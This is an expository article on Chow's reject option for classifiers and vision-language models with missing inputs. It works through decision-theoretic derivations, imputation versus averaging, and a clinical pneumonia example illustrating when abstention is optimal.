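# Chow's reject option for multimodal systems with missing inputs

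## What can a system do when one of its inputs is missing?

A classifier assigns each case one of a fixed set of answers, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A reject option, also called abstention, lets the classifier give no answer, for a stated penalty. Under Chow's rule, a result from classical decision theory, the classifier gives no answer whenever its chance of error exceeds that penalty. Many systems now use several kinds of input (images, text, sound, sensor readings), and any of them can be missing.

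Suppose a clinic uses a medical assistant built on a vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text. A doctor sends the notes of a patient with a fever and a cough, attaches a chest scan, and asks whether the patient has pneumonia. The scan fails to upload, so the assistant receives only the notes. Such failures are ordinary. *File upload errors in ChatGPT* (2026), a notice on OpenAI's status page for 2 November, was about users who could not upload files or get ChatGPT to read the files they had uploaded. An earlier notice from OpenAI (2026) covered failures and delays in uploading and processing files on 2 March.

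When the scan is missing, the assistant can do four things. It can answer from the notes alone. It can impute the scan, which means filling in a plausible one, and then answer as though nothing were missing. It can abstain, and the question may then go to a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes handing over to a human expert as a way to handle cases where a model is unsure. Or the assistant can ask the doctor to send the scan again.

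Unlike abstaining, asking for the missing input only postpones the answer, but it requires someone who can supply that input. A doctor who forgot to attach a file can do so when asked, but nobody can give a car in fog a clear view of the road. Even when the input is available, it may be expensive. Doctors use both PET and MRI scans in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, and *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) puts the cost of a PET scan at roughly ten times that of an MRI.

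In a variant of the first two choices, the system answers and also says that an input is missing. The assistant might reply that it has received no scan and that, on the notes alone, pneumonia is less likely than not. Two commercial programs that grade photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease show how this differs from a refusal. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, ran both on patients of a German diabetes centre. IDx-DR gives no grade when it cannot analyse the pictures. RetCAD marks a poor picture as not analysable and suggests referral, but still gives a disease score. The flag helps only if whoever uses the score also reads the flag. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) points out that the person or program checking a radiology report has typically not seen what the model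 received.

Research has mostly studied these choices separately. In *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compiled 354 papers and sorted the methods into four families, all of which produce an answer from incomplete inputs. Their scheme has no category for declining or asking. The literature on the reject option mentions missing inputs in passing. Hendrickx and colleagues list missing features among the reasons a model cannot tell two classes apart, and broken sensors among the reasons a case may look unlike anything in the training data.

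### Modality, mask, posterior, calibration, imputation

A modality is one kind of input. In the clinic's case, the notes are one modality and the scan is another. Research on brain tumours often divides inputs more finely, counting each sequence in an MRI examination as a separate modality. An examination consists of several sequences, each a series of pictures taken with different scanner settings.

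The missingness pattern, or mask, records which inputs are present. For notes and a scan, it can be a pair of digits, with (1, 1) meaning both are present and (1, 0) meaning only the notes are. Two modalities allow three masks with at least one input present, and four allow fifteen, so checking a system under every mask soon becomes laborious.

The posterior is the probability of each possible answer given everything the system has observed. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of patients with notes like these have pneumonia. The posterior from the notes alone is then 30% for pneumonia and 70% against. Suppose also that a quarter of these patients have a shadow on the scan, and that pneumonia is present in 90% of those with a shadow and 10% of those with a clear scan. These figures are consistent with the first, since a quarter of 90% plus three quarters of 10% is 30%. A shadow raises the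 posterior for pneumonia to 90%, and a clear scan lowers it to 10%. If the scan is missing for reasons unrelated to the patient's health, the correct posterior is still 30%.

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the assistant replies "no pneumonia" at 70% confidence for a hundred patients and is right for seventy of them, it is calibrated at that level, even though it is wrong for the other thirty. Calibration can hold under one mask and fail under another. If an assistant states 90% confidence and is right nine times in ten with a clear scan, but still states 90% from the notes alone and is right only seven times in ten, it is overconfident without the scan. Moayedikia criticizes earlier work on missing modalities for measuring the loss of accuracy but not the effect on calibration.

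Imputation means filling in a missing input, either with one likely value or by averaging over all plausible values. The two methods can give quite different results. For the patient with the cough, the most likely scan is a clear one, and an assistant that fills in a clear scan will put the probability of pneumonia at 10%. An assistant that averages over both kinds of scan, weighting each by how common it is among such patients, will put it at 30%, which is the probability the notes alone support.

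A system can fill in the missing input. Wu and colleagues describe systems that replace the missing data with zeros or random numbers, copy it from a similar case, or generate it with a second model. In one early example of generation, researchers computed PET scans from MRI scans. Filling in zeros, the crudest method, normally turns a missing image into a black one, and unless the mask is passed along with it, nothing marks the image as filler for later stages of the system.

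### How inputs are lost

An input is absent when nothing arrives. In the German retina study, this happened for 98 of 1,716 patients (5.7%). The clinic took its photographs without drops to widen the pupil, and the camera could get no picture of some eyes. Another 35 patients had some photographs but fewer than the four that IDx-DR requires.

Missing inputs can be far more common than curated datasets tend to suggest. *Multi-class glioma segmentation on real-world data with missing MRI sequences* used scans of 1,731 people with brain tumours. The 1,251 cases from BraTS, a research collection, had no gaps. Of the 480 cases from hospitals, 204 (more than four in ten) lacked one standard MRI sequence (T1-weighted, before contrast dye), 186 lacked a second (T2-weighted) and 19 lacked a third (FLAIR). Even these figures understate the problem, because the study excluded patients with too few sequences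 for a person to outline the tumour by hand. The gaps also varied with tumour type. At one hospital, 78 of the 83 lower-grade tumours in the training data lacked the T1-weighted sequence, compared with 1 of 43 glioblastomas, the most aggressive kind, which looks like the result of a scanning routine rather than chance. According to *ICYM2I* (2025), builders of autonomous-driving datasets may also discard samples in which a sensor failed, often because of extreme weather or light.

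A blank input, such as an all-black image or a recording of silence, has the right format but no content. Unlike an absent input, it will pass a simple check that a file has arrived.

Inputs can be damaged to varying degrees. MRI scans take minutes, and they blur if the patient moves. Krag, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI*, examined the scans of 775 people with suspected stroke at a Danish hospital and found motion artefacts in 57 (7.4%). In 36 scans (4.6%), at least one sequence was too poor for diagnosis, though the others might still be usable. Here too the loss was uneven, since older patients and patients with weakness in a limb were more likely to have blurred scans.

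Swapped inputs are harder to count. A swapped image is intact but shows the wrong thing, such as a scan filed under the wrong patient or, in an example from Ahmed and colleagues, an outdated screenshot. Estimates of how often hospitals mix up patients' images vary widely. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* cites one estimate that a hospital misfiles 0.075% of its radiographs and another, for near misses, of 0.002%. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* reports 67 wrong-patient errors in 1.7 million examinations at a large academic hospital and states that this is a lower bound. Any such count can only be a lower bound, since swaps that nobody notices leave no record.

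The remedy in that last work was a second input, a photograph of the patient taken along with the X-ray. Staff noticed one wrong-patient error within the first 350 examinations and another shortly before the 8,000th. Two errors are too few to estimate a rate, but staff caught both because the photograph and the X-ray did not match. The last way to lose an input is for a second one to contradict it. If the notes record the removal of the right lung and the scan shows two healthy lungs, both inputs are present and readable, but at least one is wrong, and the contradiction alone is not enough to tell which.

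How much any of these losses matters depends on the question. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, sort the images in exam questions into four levels, from decorative, where the question hardly needs the image, to exclusive, where the answer depends entirely on it. They call a question answerable if the available evidence clearly supports at least one answer, and unanswerable if the evidence doesn't settle the question, including when two competing answers are equally defensible. By that standard, the clinic's assistant could still say from the notes how long the patient has had a fever, but not which lung has the shadow.

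### Losses on record and losses to detect

The choice among the four courses often depends less on why an input was lost than on whether the system has a correct mask. With a mask of (1, 0), the assistant can work out what the notes alone support. If the upload delivers a black square or another patient's scan, a mask based on which files arrived is still (1, 1), so the assistant must first detect the loss from the contents.

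In 2022, the inclinometer on NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity, which measured the craft's tilt before take-off, stopped working. NASA's *Keeping Our Sense of Direction* describes the repair. Engineers sent up a software patch that intercepted the meaningless data from the failed instrument and replaced it with readings built from another sensor, so that the navigation software would run as before. The team chose this imputation deliberately, expecting the substitute to be somewhat less accurate but judging it good enough for a safe take-off. They had written the patch before the craft landed, in case they needed it.

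Glare, dust or fog can blind a camera without switching it off. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes this problem in Tesla's driver-assistance software, which relies only on cameras to see the road. Tesla had fitted its cars with a system to detect lost visibility, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either missed the loss or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's own analysis found that an updated detector might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents under investigation.

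Detecting a missing input also involves judging how poor an input must be to count as missing. IDx-DR could not analyse the photographs of 438 patients at the German clinic. RetCAD, which scores picture quality from 0 to 100 and flags anything under 25, flagged pictures from 120, although the patients came from the same clinic and mostly had the same photographs taken.

When an upload fails, the software that handles the file may well register the error, but that does not help if the model receives only the text and a question that presupposes an image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mirage* that a model in this position may fail silently, for example by suggesting melanoma from a skin photograph that never uploaded. They call such an answer a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues explain it as unrequested, undisclosed imputation, in which the model answers roughly as if it had been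 given the image most likely to accompany the question.

### Imputing and abstaining

When an input is missing, a system can use imputation to compute a probability and then use that probability to decide whether to abstain, so it doesn't have to choose between imputation and abstention.

The example of the patient with the cough shows how imputation and Chow's rule work together. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of 0.2. Under Chow's rule, the assistant then answers only if its most likely answer has a probability of at least 0.8. An assistant that averages over the plausible scans gives "no pneumonia" a probability of 0.7 and abstains, while one that fills in a clear scan gives it 0.9 and answers. Both impute the scan and follow the rule, but the second answers because it treats a guess about the scan as if it were the actual scan.

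So Chow's rule can only be as good as the probability it uses. If a multimodal system is missing an image it would normally have, whether the rule still leads to the right behaviour depends a good deal on whether a real classifier or vision-language model produces a probability closer to the 70% or to the 90%.

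## What does Chow's rule say, and why is it optimal?

Chow's rule, which makes the clinic's assistant abstain at 70%, began with machines for reading cheques. In 1957 C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation published *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, on recognizing numerals printed in magnetic ink. Chow published *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* at IBM in 1970. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

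A cheque reader of that period magnetised the ink, passed the character under a read head, and compared the electrical signal with the ideal signal for each numeral or symbol. The match was seldom perfect because of worn print and electrical noise. One crude safeguard was to reject a character whenever the second-best match came too close to the best. Chow looked for the best possible safeguard. The designer would assign a penalty to every kind of misreading and to rejection, and the machine would choose the decision with the lowest expected penalty for each character. Rejected characters went for a second scan or to a person.

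### Deriving the rule

Let a right answer have a loss of 0, a wrong answer a loss of 1, and an abstention a loss of c, the rejection cost. Let pᵢ be the posterior probability of class i. If the classifier answers with class i, it is wrong with probability 1 − pᵢ, so its expected loss is 1 − pᵢ, which is smallest for the most probable class. If it abstains, its loss is c whatever the true class is.

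It should therefore answer if 1 minus the largest posterior is at most c, or equivalently, if the largest posterior is at least 1 − c. Otherwise it should abstain. If the two losses are equal, either choice is optimal.

Each decision affects only the loss in its own case, so a classifier that always chooses the option with the smaller expected loss has the lowest average loss that any rule can achieve with the same observations.

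For the patient with the cough, answering from the notes alone has an expected loss of 0.3. Abstaining has a loss of c = 0.2, so the assistant abstains. If a scan showed a shadow, the expected loss of answering would fall to 0.1, and the assistant would answer.

Real costs can be rescaled so that a right answer costs 0, a wrong answer 1 and an abstention c. Then c is the cost of an abstention minus that of a right answer, divided by the cost of a wrong answer minus that of a right answer. If a right answer costs a clinic 20 euros, a referral to a specialist 100 and a wrong answer 420, then c is (100 − 20) / (420 − 20), or 0.2.

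With two possible answers, yes and no, let p be the probability of yes. The classifier answers yes if p is at least 1 − c, answers no if p is at most c, and abstains otherwise. At c = 0.2, it abstains when p is between 20% and 80%. This range narrows as c, the loss from abstaining, increases, and it closes at c = 0.5. The more probable answer always has a probability of at least 50%, so its expected loss is at most 0.5, and abstaining is worse than answering whenever c is above 0.5.

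With more classes, the limit is higher. The largest of n posteriors can be as low as 1/n, so abstaining can reduce the expected loss for any c below 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten numerals. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) nevertheless keep c below 0.5 for any number of classes, as most work on the subject does. They reason that a classifier meant to avoid harmful mistakes should abstain whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right.

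At the other extreme, if abstaining carries no penalty, a classifier can minimize its expected loss by always abstaining. Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, raise this point against the practice in quantum physics of discarding measurement results that do not show the desired event. Unless experimenters penalize discarding, the theory allows them to discard all their data. The same objection applies to praising a system for its low error rate without mentioning how often it answers.

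### When some errors are worse than others

Chow's first paper already allowed a different loss for each kind of confusion. Reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine, presumably because an asterisk in the middle of an amount is more obviously an error. To find the expected loss of each possible answer, the classifier multiplies the posterior of each class by the loss from giving that answer when that class is the true one, then adds the products. It compares the smallest total with the loss from abstaining.

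Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia has a loss of 1, a false alarm 0.4 and an abstention 0.2. If the probability of pneumonia is p, the expected loss is p for answering "no pneumonia" and 0.4 × (1 − p) for answering "pneumonia". The assistant should therefore say "no pneumonia" when p is below 20%, abstain between 20% and 50%, and say "pneumonia" above 50%. At 55%, it should answer "pneumonia" despite a 45% chance of being wrong, because the expected loss of 0.18 is lower than the 0.2 for abstaining. A single confidence threshold can't reproduce this rule, which requires 80% confidence to say "no pneumonia" but only 50% to say "pneumonia".

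*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) gives the general form of the rule, which covers any loss and any trained model, even one whose answers are not the best available. The system should abstain when the expected loss of the model's answer, given the input, reaches c.

Chow's rule is optimal when the objective is low average loss, and a different objective can produce a different rule. Soen looks for an imaginary population of cases that resembles the real one but on which the model does well, then rejects the cases that are much rarer in the imaginary population than in the real one. If the imaginary population covers only inputs, one standard measure of resemblance gives Chow's rule. If it covers inputs and answers together, the rule generally rejects fewer cases.

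### Trading errors for rejections

Abstaining on a doubtful case may prevent an error, but it may also discard a correct answer. Suppose a classifier faces 1,000 cases. Its best answer has a 95% chance of being correct in 500 of them, 80% in 300 and 60% in 200. If it answers all of them, it can expect 25 + 60 + 80 = 165 errors. The table shows what happens under Chow's rule as the penalty for abstaining falls. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases that the classifier answers.

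| Rejection cost c | Cases answered | Expected errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 165 | 16.5% |
| 0.3 | 800 | 85 | 10.6% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 25 | 5.0% |

Rejecting the 200 most doubtful cases removes 80 errors and 120 correct answers. Rejecting the next 300 removes 60 errors and 240 correct answers. On average, each rejection prevents 0.4 errors in the first group and 0.2 in the second.

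Chow's second paper gives the general relation between E, the share of all cases that the classifier gets wrong, and R, the share that it rejects. At a rejection cost of c, the slope of the curve of E against R is −c, so at the margin one more rejection prevents c of an error. Early rejections prevent more errors than later ones, and removing the last few errors takes a great many rejections, which Chow noted was also common experience with real machines. The selective risk can never exceed c, since no single answer has a chance of error above c. It is usually well below c, as in the table.

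A less obvious consequence is that the error rate follows from the rejections alone:

E(c) = −∫₀ᶜ s dR(s)

When the cost rises from s to slightly more than s, the system accepts a few more cases, each with a chance of error of about s. Multiplying the number of these cases by s and adding up the results for all values of s from 0 to c gives the total number of errors. This kind of sum gave the 165 errors above without requiring the right answer to any case. That was a practical advantage, because a machine records its own rejections, but a person has to check its readings to find its errors.

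The calculation is only as accurate as the posteriors it uses. Chow suggested using this dependence to test the model, which is in effect a test of calibration. If the curve computed from the model differs from the curve measured by checking its answers, the model's assumptions about the data are wrong.

### Three ways to set the threshold

A hospital may find it hard to choose a value for c, particularly if errors harm patients' health and abstentions take up staff time. It can instead require that no more than, say, 8% of answers be wrong, and maximize the number of answers within that limit. Or it might require an answer in at least 80% of cases and minimize the selective risk.

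Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that both limits lead to the same kind of strategy as a fixed cost. The system picks the answer with the lowest expected loss, ranks the cases by that loss, and abstains on those above a cut-off. Unless a strategy follows this ranking, it can be improved by swapping cases. For example, if a system answers a case with a 40% chance of error and declines an equally common one with a 20% chance, swapping the two keeps the answer rate the same and reduces errors.

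In the example of the 1,000 cases, a minimum answer rate of 80% leads to the same decisions as c = 0.3. A limit of 8% on selective risk falls between two rows of the table. The system is well within the limit with 500 answers and over it with 800, so it does best by also answering 125 of the 300 middling cases, picked at random, which gives 50 errors in 625 answers. Franc and colleagues found that random choice is necessary only for cases exactly at the cut-off, so it is hardly needed if every case has a slightly different risk.

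Despite this equivalence, a limit and a cost work differently in practice. Under the 8% limit, some patients get an answer with a 20% chance of error, because safer answers to other patients keep the average error within the limit. The cut-off also depends on the mix of cases. If more uploads fail next month, more cases will be doubtful, and the old cut-off may no longer keep selective risk under 8%. With a fixed cost, the decision for a given patient depends only on that patient's posterior.

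### What the proof assumes

Chow's derivation is short because it takes a good deal for granted:

- The classifier knows the true posterior. Chow's first paper assumed that the designer knew how print wears and how noise behaves, and admitted that realistic estimates were hard to get.
- The designer knows the rejection cost, and it is constant. The hundredth abstention of the day costs the same as the first, even if the specialist who receives the referrals is by then overwhelmed. How costs behave in practice is a separate matter.
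- The cases in use come from the same source as the training cases. This matters because a real system has to learn its posterior from examples, and what it learned may not hold for a different population.

When an input is missing, the first and third assumptions are the most likely to fail. The rule requires only that the posterior be correct given the available inputs, so it still applies when some are missing.

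### How accurate must the posterior be?

The first assumption is stronger than necessary. At c = 0.2, the classifier only has to determine whether the probability of its best answer is above or below 80%. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

They use this to build a classifier that never estimates a probability. For a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2, they would train one classifier with a penalty of 0.8 for a false yes and 0.2 for a false no, so that it learns to predict yes only when the probability of yes is above 80%. They would train a second with the penalties reversed, which learns to predict yes above 20%. If both classifiers predict the same answer, the system gives that answer. If their predictions differ, the probability lies between 20% and 80%, and the system abstains. For more than two classes, they use one such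 classifier per class and abstain if none predicts yes. This method is useful because the probabilities from large neural networks are often unreliable. Its drawback is that training depends on the value of c, so a hospital that wants to change c needs a new classifier.

For systems that do state a probability, an error in it is therefore harmless unless the stated and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If the assistant picks the right answer and states 99% when the truth is 85%, it is badly overconfident but still makes the correct decision at c = 0.2. If it states 82% when the truth is 78%, it answers when it should have abstained, but this only raises the expected loss from 0.2 to 0.22. When an error changes the decision, the extra expected loss equals the distance from the true probability to the threshold. The assistant that filled in a clear scan stated 90%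 when the notes supported only 70%, so its expected loss was 0.1 higher per patient.

Calibration therefore matters most at confidence levels near 1 − c, and a measure of average calibration across all levels can miss a problem there. If a system is calibrated, Chow's rule makes the best use of its stated confidence, but that confidence may not reflect everything the system has observed. For example, an assistant that ignored scans and stated 70% for every patient with notes like these would be perfectly calibrated, but under Chow's rule it would abstain every time, at a loss of 0.2. An assistant that used the scans would answer every time, at an expected loss of 0.1.

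If the hospital works with a limit instead of a cost, Franc and colleagues show that the system only needs a score that ranks cases correctly by risk, because the hospital can find the cut-off by trying the system on cases with known answers. Overstating confidence on every case does no harm if the ranking is still correct.

### Separate thresholds for separate classes

A single reject threshold cannot correct estimated posteriors that rank cases in the wrong order. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) illustrates this with two overlapping classes. The classifier estimates the posteriors well where the classes are far apart, but in the overlap it overestimates the first class and underestimates the second. With one threshold, it accepts too many doubtful cases as the first class and rejects too many cases of the second class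 that it should accept. Raising the threshold corrects the first problem but worsens the second. A higher threshold for the first class and a lower one for the second give the same decisions as Chow's rule would with the true posteriors.

They tested the idea on satellite-style mapping of farmland near Feltwell in England. The task was to classify each of 10,944 pixels as sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes or carrots, using six optical and nine radar readings per pixel. They tried a neural network and a method that classifies each pixel by its 21 nearest neighbours. With both methods, class-specific thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at rejection rates up to 20%.

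The result is weaker than it looks, because Fumera and colleagues set the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels they used to measure accuracy, and five adjustable numbers will usually fit a given set of data better than one. Their general theorem, that some set of class thresholds always does at least as well as a single threshold, doesn't show that class thresholds do better, since one can always give every class the same threshold. The two-class example is more convincing. It also shows that the method can correct errors that depend on the predicted class, but not errors that depend on something else, such as which inputs are missing.

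### Too little training data

Posteriors are often wrong because the system has seen too few examples. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) separates epistemic uncertainty, which more training data would remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data one collects.

Suppose a hospital has seen few patients of a certain kind, and its records fit two hypotheses equally well. Under one, 90% of such patients have pneumonia, and under the other, 10% do. Averaging the two gives a posterior of 50%, so any answer has an expected loss of 0.5. Someone who knew which hypothesis was true would have an expected loss of only 0.1. The difference of 0.4 comes from the lack of data, and Franc and Paplham call it regret. Now suppose the hospital has seen thousands of patients of a second kind, exactly half of whom had pneumonia. The posterior is again 50% and the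 expected loss again 0.5, but the regret is zero, because nobody with the same observations could do better.

Under Chow's rule with c = 0.2, the system abstains for both kinds of patient. Franc and Paplham's epistemic rejector abstains only when the regret exceeds a set threshold, so it would decline the first kind and answer the second with about chance accuracy. It is therefore a poor replacement for Chow's rule when the aim is to avoid errors, but better suited to finding cases where more training data would help. It would also often answer the clinic's question without the scan if it had learned from plenty of notes, because the regret compares its predictions only with those of an ideal predictor that sees the same notes.

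Franc and Paplham ran a simulation in which a program predicted numbers from a random cubic curve with added noise. Over 3,000 trials at each training set size, the epistemic rejector had the lowest regret among the cases it accepted, as expected, since it minimises regret by construction. With little data, a rejector based on total uncertainty did almost as well. They left real tasks, where regret is much harder to compute, to later work.

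Chow's rule can still work when data is scarce. The system can average over all the hypotheses that fit its data, weighting each by its plausibility, and apply the usual threshold to the resulting posterior. In the first example, this gives 50%, so the system correctly abstains. A system that picked a single hypothesis and used its 90% would have answered, making the same mistake as one that fills in a single likely scan instead of averaging over the plausible ones.

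### Ambiguous cases and novel cases

Averaging only works if one of the hypotheses is true. A case may also be so unlike the training data that none of them is useful for predicting it. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two types of rejection. In ambiguity rejection, the system declines to answer because it cannot learn the right relation between input and answer for cases like this one. The classes may overlap there, or the model may be too simple, as when it fits a straight boundary to classes separated by a curve. In novelty rejection, the system declines because the case is too different from the training data. For instance, someone may have designed the input to fool it, or the population may have changed since training.

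Chow's rule is a form of ambiguity rejection, and it can fail badly on novel cases. Many simple classifiers become more confident the further a case lies from the boundary between the classes, so an input far from all the training data can get a posterior close to 100% and easily pass the threshold. An epistemic rejector does better on such inputs, because having few training examples nearby usually means high regret, but it too depends on a suitable family of models.

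The usual remedy is a separate filter that compares each input with the training data before it reaches the classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter works with any classifier and makes the reason for a rejection clear. But the filter has no information about the classifier's mistakes, so it can't detect ambiguous inputs, which have to be rejected using the classifier's output. A system that receives both unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs therefore needs both checks. In the clinic, a filter trained on ordinary chest scans would probably reject a black square, but it would accept a scan from the wrong patient, because that scan looks ordinary.

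## What does the rule prescribe when an input is missing?

When the scan fails to upload, Chow's rule applies to the posterior given what the classifier observed, which is the notes and the fact that no scan arrived. The threshold is still 1 − c, with no extra penalty for the missing scan.

What does change is how the classifier gets its posterior. If it learned from notes and scans together, it computes the probability of pneumonia given both, and it now needs the probability given the notes alone. The law of total probability connects the two:

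P(answer | notes) = Σ P(answer | notes, scan) × P(scan | notes)

The sum is the weighted average over plausible scans that gave the 30% for the patient with the cough. Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, proved that such averaging gives the best prediction from incomplete inputs. They assume that the predictor is already optimal on complete inputs, that the weights are correct, and that the chance of losing an input depends only on inputs that are always present. If the absence of a scan gives further information about the patient, the posterior must also depend on the mask. *Sharing pattern submodels for prediction with missing values* (2022) therefore defines the best predictor as a function of both the observed values and the mask.

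It is impossible to sum over every possible scan, so in practice a second model draws a sample of plausible ones, a procedure called multiple imputation. This can take a lot of computation. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) notes that it may require several trained models, each run on several completed versions of every new case.

### The missing scan, worked through

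Suppose 1,000 patients have notes like those of the patient with the cough, and all their scans fail to upload. On the figures used so far, 250 of them have a shadow, and 225 of those have pneumonia. Of the other 750, whose scans are clear, 75 have pneumonia. In total, 300 have the disease and 700 do not.

An assistant that fills in the likeliest scan gives all 1,000 patients a clear one. It favours "no pneumonia" at 90% confidence, so it expects 100 errors if it answers, but it would make 300. An assistant that averages over both kinds of scan favours the same answer at 70% and expects 300 errors. If both had to answer every case, they would have exactly the same accuracy. They differ only in when they abstain:

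| Rejection cost c | Filling in a clear scan | True expected loss | Averaging | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | abstains | 0.05 | abstains | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | answers | 0.3 | abstains | 0.2 |
| 0.35 | answers | 0.3 | answers | 0.3 |

At c = 0.35, filling in the clear scan does no harm, because 70% confidence is enough to justify an answer. Abstaining would be a mistake, since it has a loss of 0.35 and answering has an expected loss of 0.3. A clinic that forbids its assistant to answer without a scan therefore departs from Chow's rule as much as one that makes it answer every time.

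The imputed scan changes the decision only when c is between 0.1 and 0.3. Below 0.1, even 90% confidence is too low to answer, and above 0.3, 70% is high enough. In between, imputation raises the stated confidence above the threshold, so the system answers when it should abstain, and the extra loss is 0.3 − c. This loss is largest when c is near 0.1.

Filling in the most likely value can also make a system too cautious. Suppose that in another group of patients, 40% have a faint haze, the most common finding, and 30% have each of two other findings. Pneumonia is present in 40% of patients with a haze and in 2% of the rest. An assistant that fills in a haze is 60% confident in "no pneumonia" and abstains at c = 0.2. Averaging over the three findings gives 82.8% confidence, so the assistant should have answered.

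Sometimes the filled-in value even leads to the wrong answer. *Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models* (Saar-Tsechansky and Provost, 2007) gives an example where the missing feature has one value in 40% of cases and two others in 30% each. The probability that a case is positive is 80% if the feature has its most common value and 10% otherwise. A system that fills in the most common value answers "positive" with 80% confidence but is right only 38% of the time. Averaging over the three possible values gives "negative" a probability of 62%.

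### Average first, then decide

At c = 0.2, the assistant abstains when the scan is missing, even though it would answer with the scan, whatever it showed. A shadow would make the assistant 90% confident in one answer and a clear scan would make it 90% confident in the opposite answer, so without the scan neither answer is probable enough to give.

Suppose the assistant draws twenty plausible scans, five with a shadow and fifteen without. It should average the probability of each answer over the twenty scans, which gives 30% for pneumonia and 70% for no pneumonia, and only then pick the larger and compare it with the threshold. Two mistakes are easy to make in software. If the assistant instead averages its confidence in the more likely answer for each scan, it gets 90% and answers. If it applies Chow's rule to each completed case and takes a vote, it abstains on none of the twenty, and "no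 pneumonia" wins by fifteen to five.

Filling in the average value instead of the most likely one doesn't solve the problem either. Josse and colleagues give an example in which an input is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the outcome equals its square plus noise. If the input is missing, filling in its mean of 1/2 and squaring it gives a prediction of 1/4, but the true average outcome is 1/3. The two values agree when the relation between input and outcome is linear, but the relation between a scan and the probability of disease seldom is. They also agree when the remaining inputs determine the missing one exactly, as when the clinic has a second copy of the same scan, because there is then only one plausible value to fill in.

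### What losing an input costs

Even a system with perfect posteriors generally does worse with fewer inputs, and a short argument from convexity shows that it can never do better on average. The least achievable expected loss is the smallest of the losses that Chow's rule compares:

L(p) = min(c, 1 − p₁, …, 1 − pₙ)

Each term is a straight-line function of the posterior p. The minimum of several straight lines is concave, and the value of a concave function at an average is never below the average of its values. Since the posterior without the scan is the average of the posteriors with it, the least achievable loss without the scan is at least the average of the least achievable losses with it. Intuitively, an assistant that has the scan can always ignore it, so having the scan cannot raise the least achievable loss on average.

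In the clinic at c = 0.2, the lowest expected loss is 0.1 with the scan and 0.2 without it, so recovering the scan is worthwhile only if doing so adds no more than 0.1 to the expected loss. At c = 0.05, the assistant abstains whatever the scan shows, so a failed upload doesn't increase its expected loss.

The result holds on average, but confidence in a single case can rise when an input is missing. For example, a group of patients might have a 10% probability of pneumonia based on their notes. One in ten has a doubtful shadow on the scan, which raises the probability to 55%, and the other nine have a clear scan, which lowers it to 5%. If the scan is missing for a patient with the shadow, the assistant goes from 55% confidence in "pneumonia" to 90% confidence in "no pneumonia". At c = 0.2, it answers instead of abstaining. That is the right decision given the notes alone, even though the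 scan would have shown that this patient was a doubtful case. If scans are missing for the whole group, the average loss still rises from 0.065 to 0.1.

Moayedikia argues that a system which keeps its accuracy when a modality is absent, but doesn't adjust its uncertainty, is miscalibrated by definition. This is reasonable for the system as a whole if the modality is informative. But lowering the confidence of every answer given without a scan would be a mistake, because in this example the correct confidence for some patients is higher without one. Average confidence can't be higher without the scan if the system's posteriors are correct both with and without it, because confidence is the largest posterior probability, which is a convex function of the posterior. In this example, average confidence is 90% without the scan and 91% with it.

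The convexity result also holds only for a classifier that makes the best possible use of each input. A real classifier may have learned to use an input badly, perhaps from too few examples, and it can then perform better without that input.

### Training on filled-in cases

So far, the assistant has learned from complete cases and encounters missing scans only in use. The conclusion is quite different if scans were also missing from its training cases and were replaced with the same filler. Josse and colleagues proved that replacing a missing input with any constant can then give the best possible prediction, provided that there is enough training data, the learning method is flexible enough, and the absence is uninformative given the other inputs. They present this as a defence of a crude practice that statisticians have long criticised for distorting the data.

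Suppose that a black square replaces every missing scan in training. No real scan is a black square, so the square acts as a label for "missing". The assistant learns that 30% of patients with a black square and notes like these have pneumonia, and it gets this figure without simulating any scans.

However, the filler must be distinguishable from real data. Suppose that half of 2,000 patients have a scan and that the clinic fills in a clear scan for the rest, both in training and in use. The assistant receives 1,750 clear scans, of which 750 are real and 1,000 are filler. Pneumonia is present in 75 of the patients with real clear scans and 300 of those with filler, or 21.4% overall. The assistant's confidence in "no pneumonia" is then 78.6% for all 1,750 patients. At c = 0.2 it abstains on all of them, including the 750 with a real clear scan, for whom it should have given an answer. The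 proof avoids this by assuming that inputs vary continuously, so that real data almost never equals the filler.

*What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) extends the result to any reason for missing values and almost any way of filling them in, again provided the predictor is trained on the filled-in data. It also proves that combining the best possible imputer with the best possible predictor for complete data is not optimal in general. A hospital that connects an excellent scan generator to an excellent diagnostic model for complete data may therefore still get the wrong probabilities.

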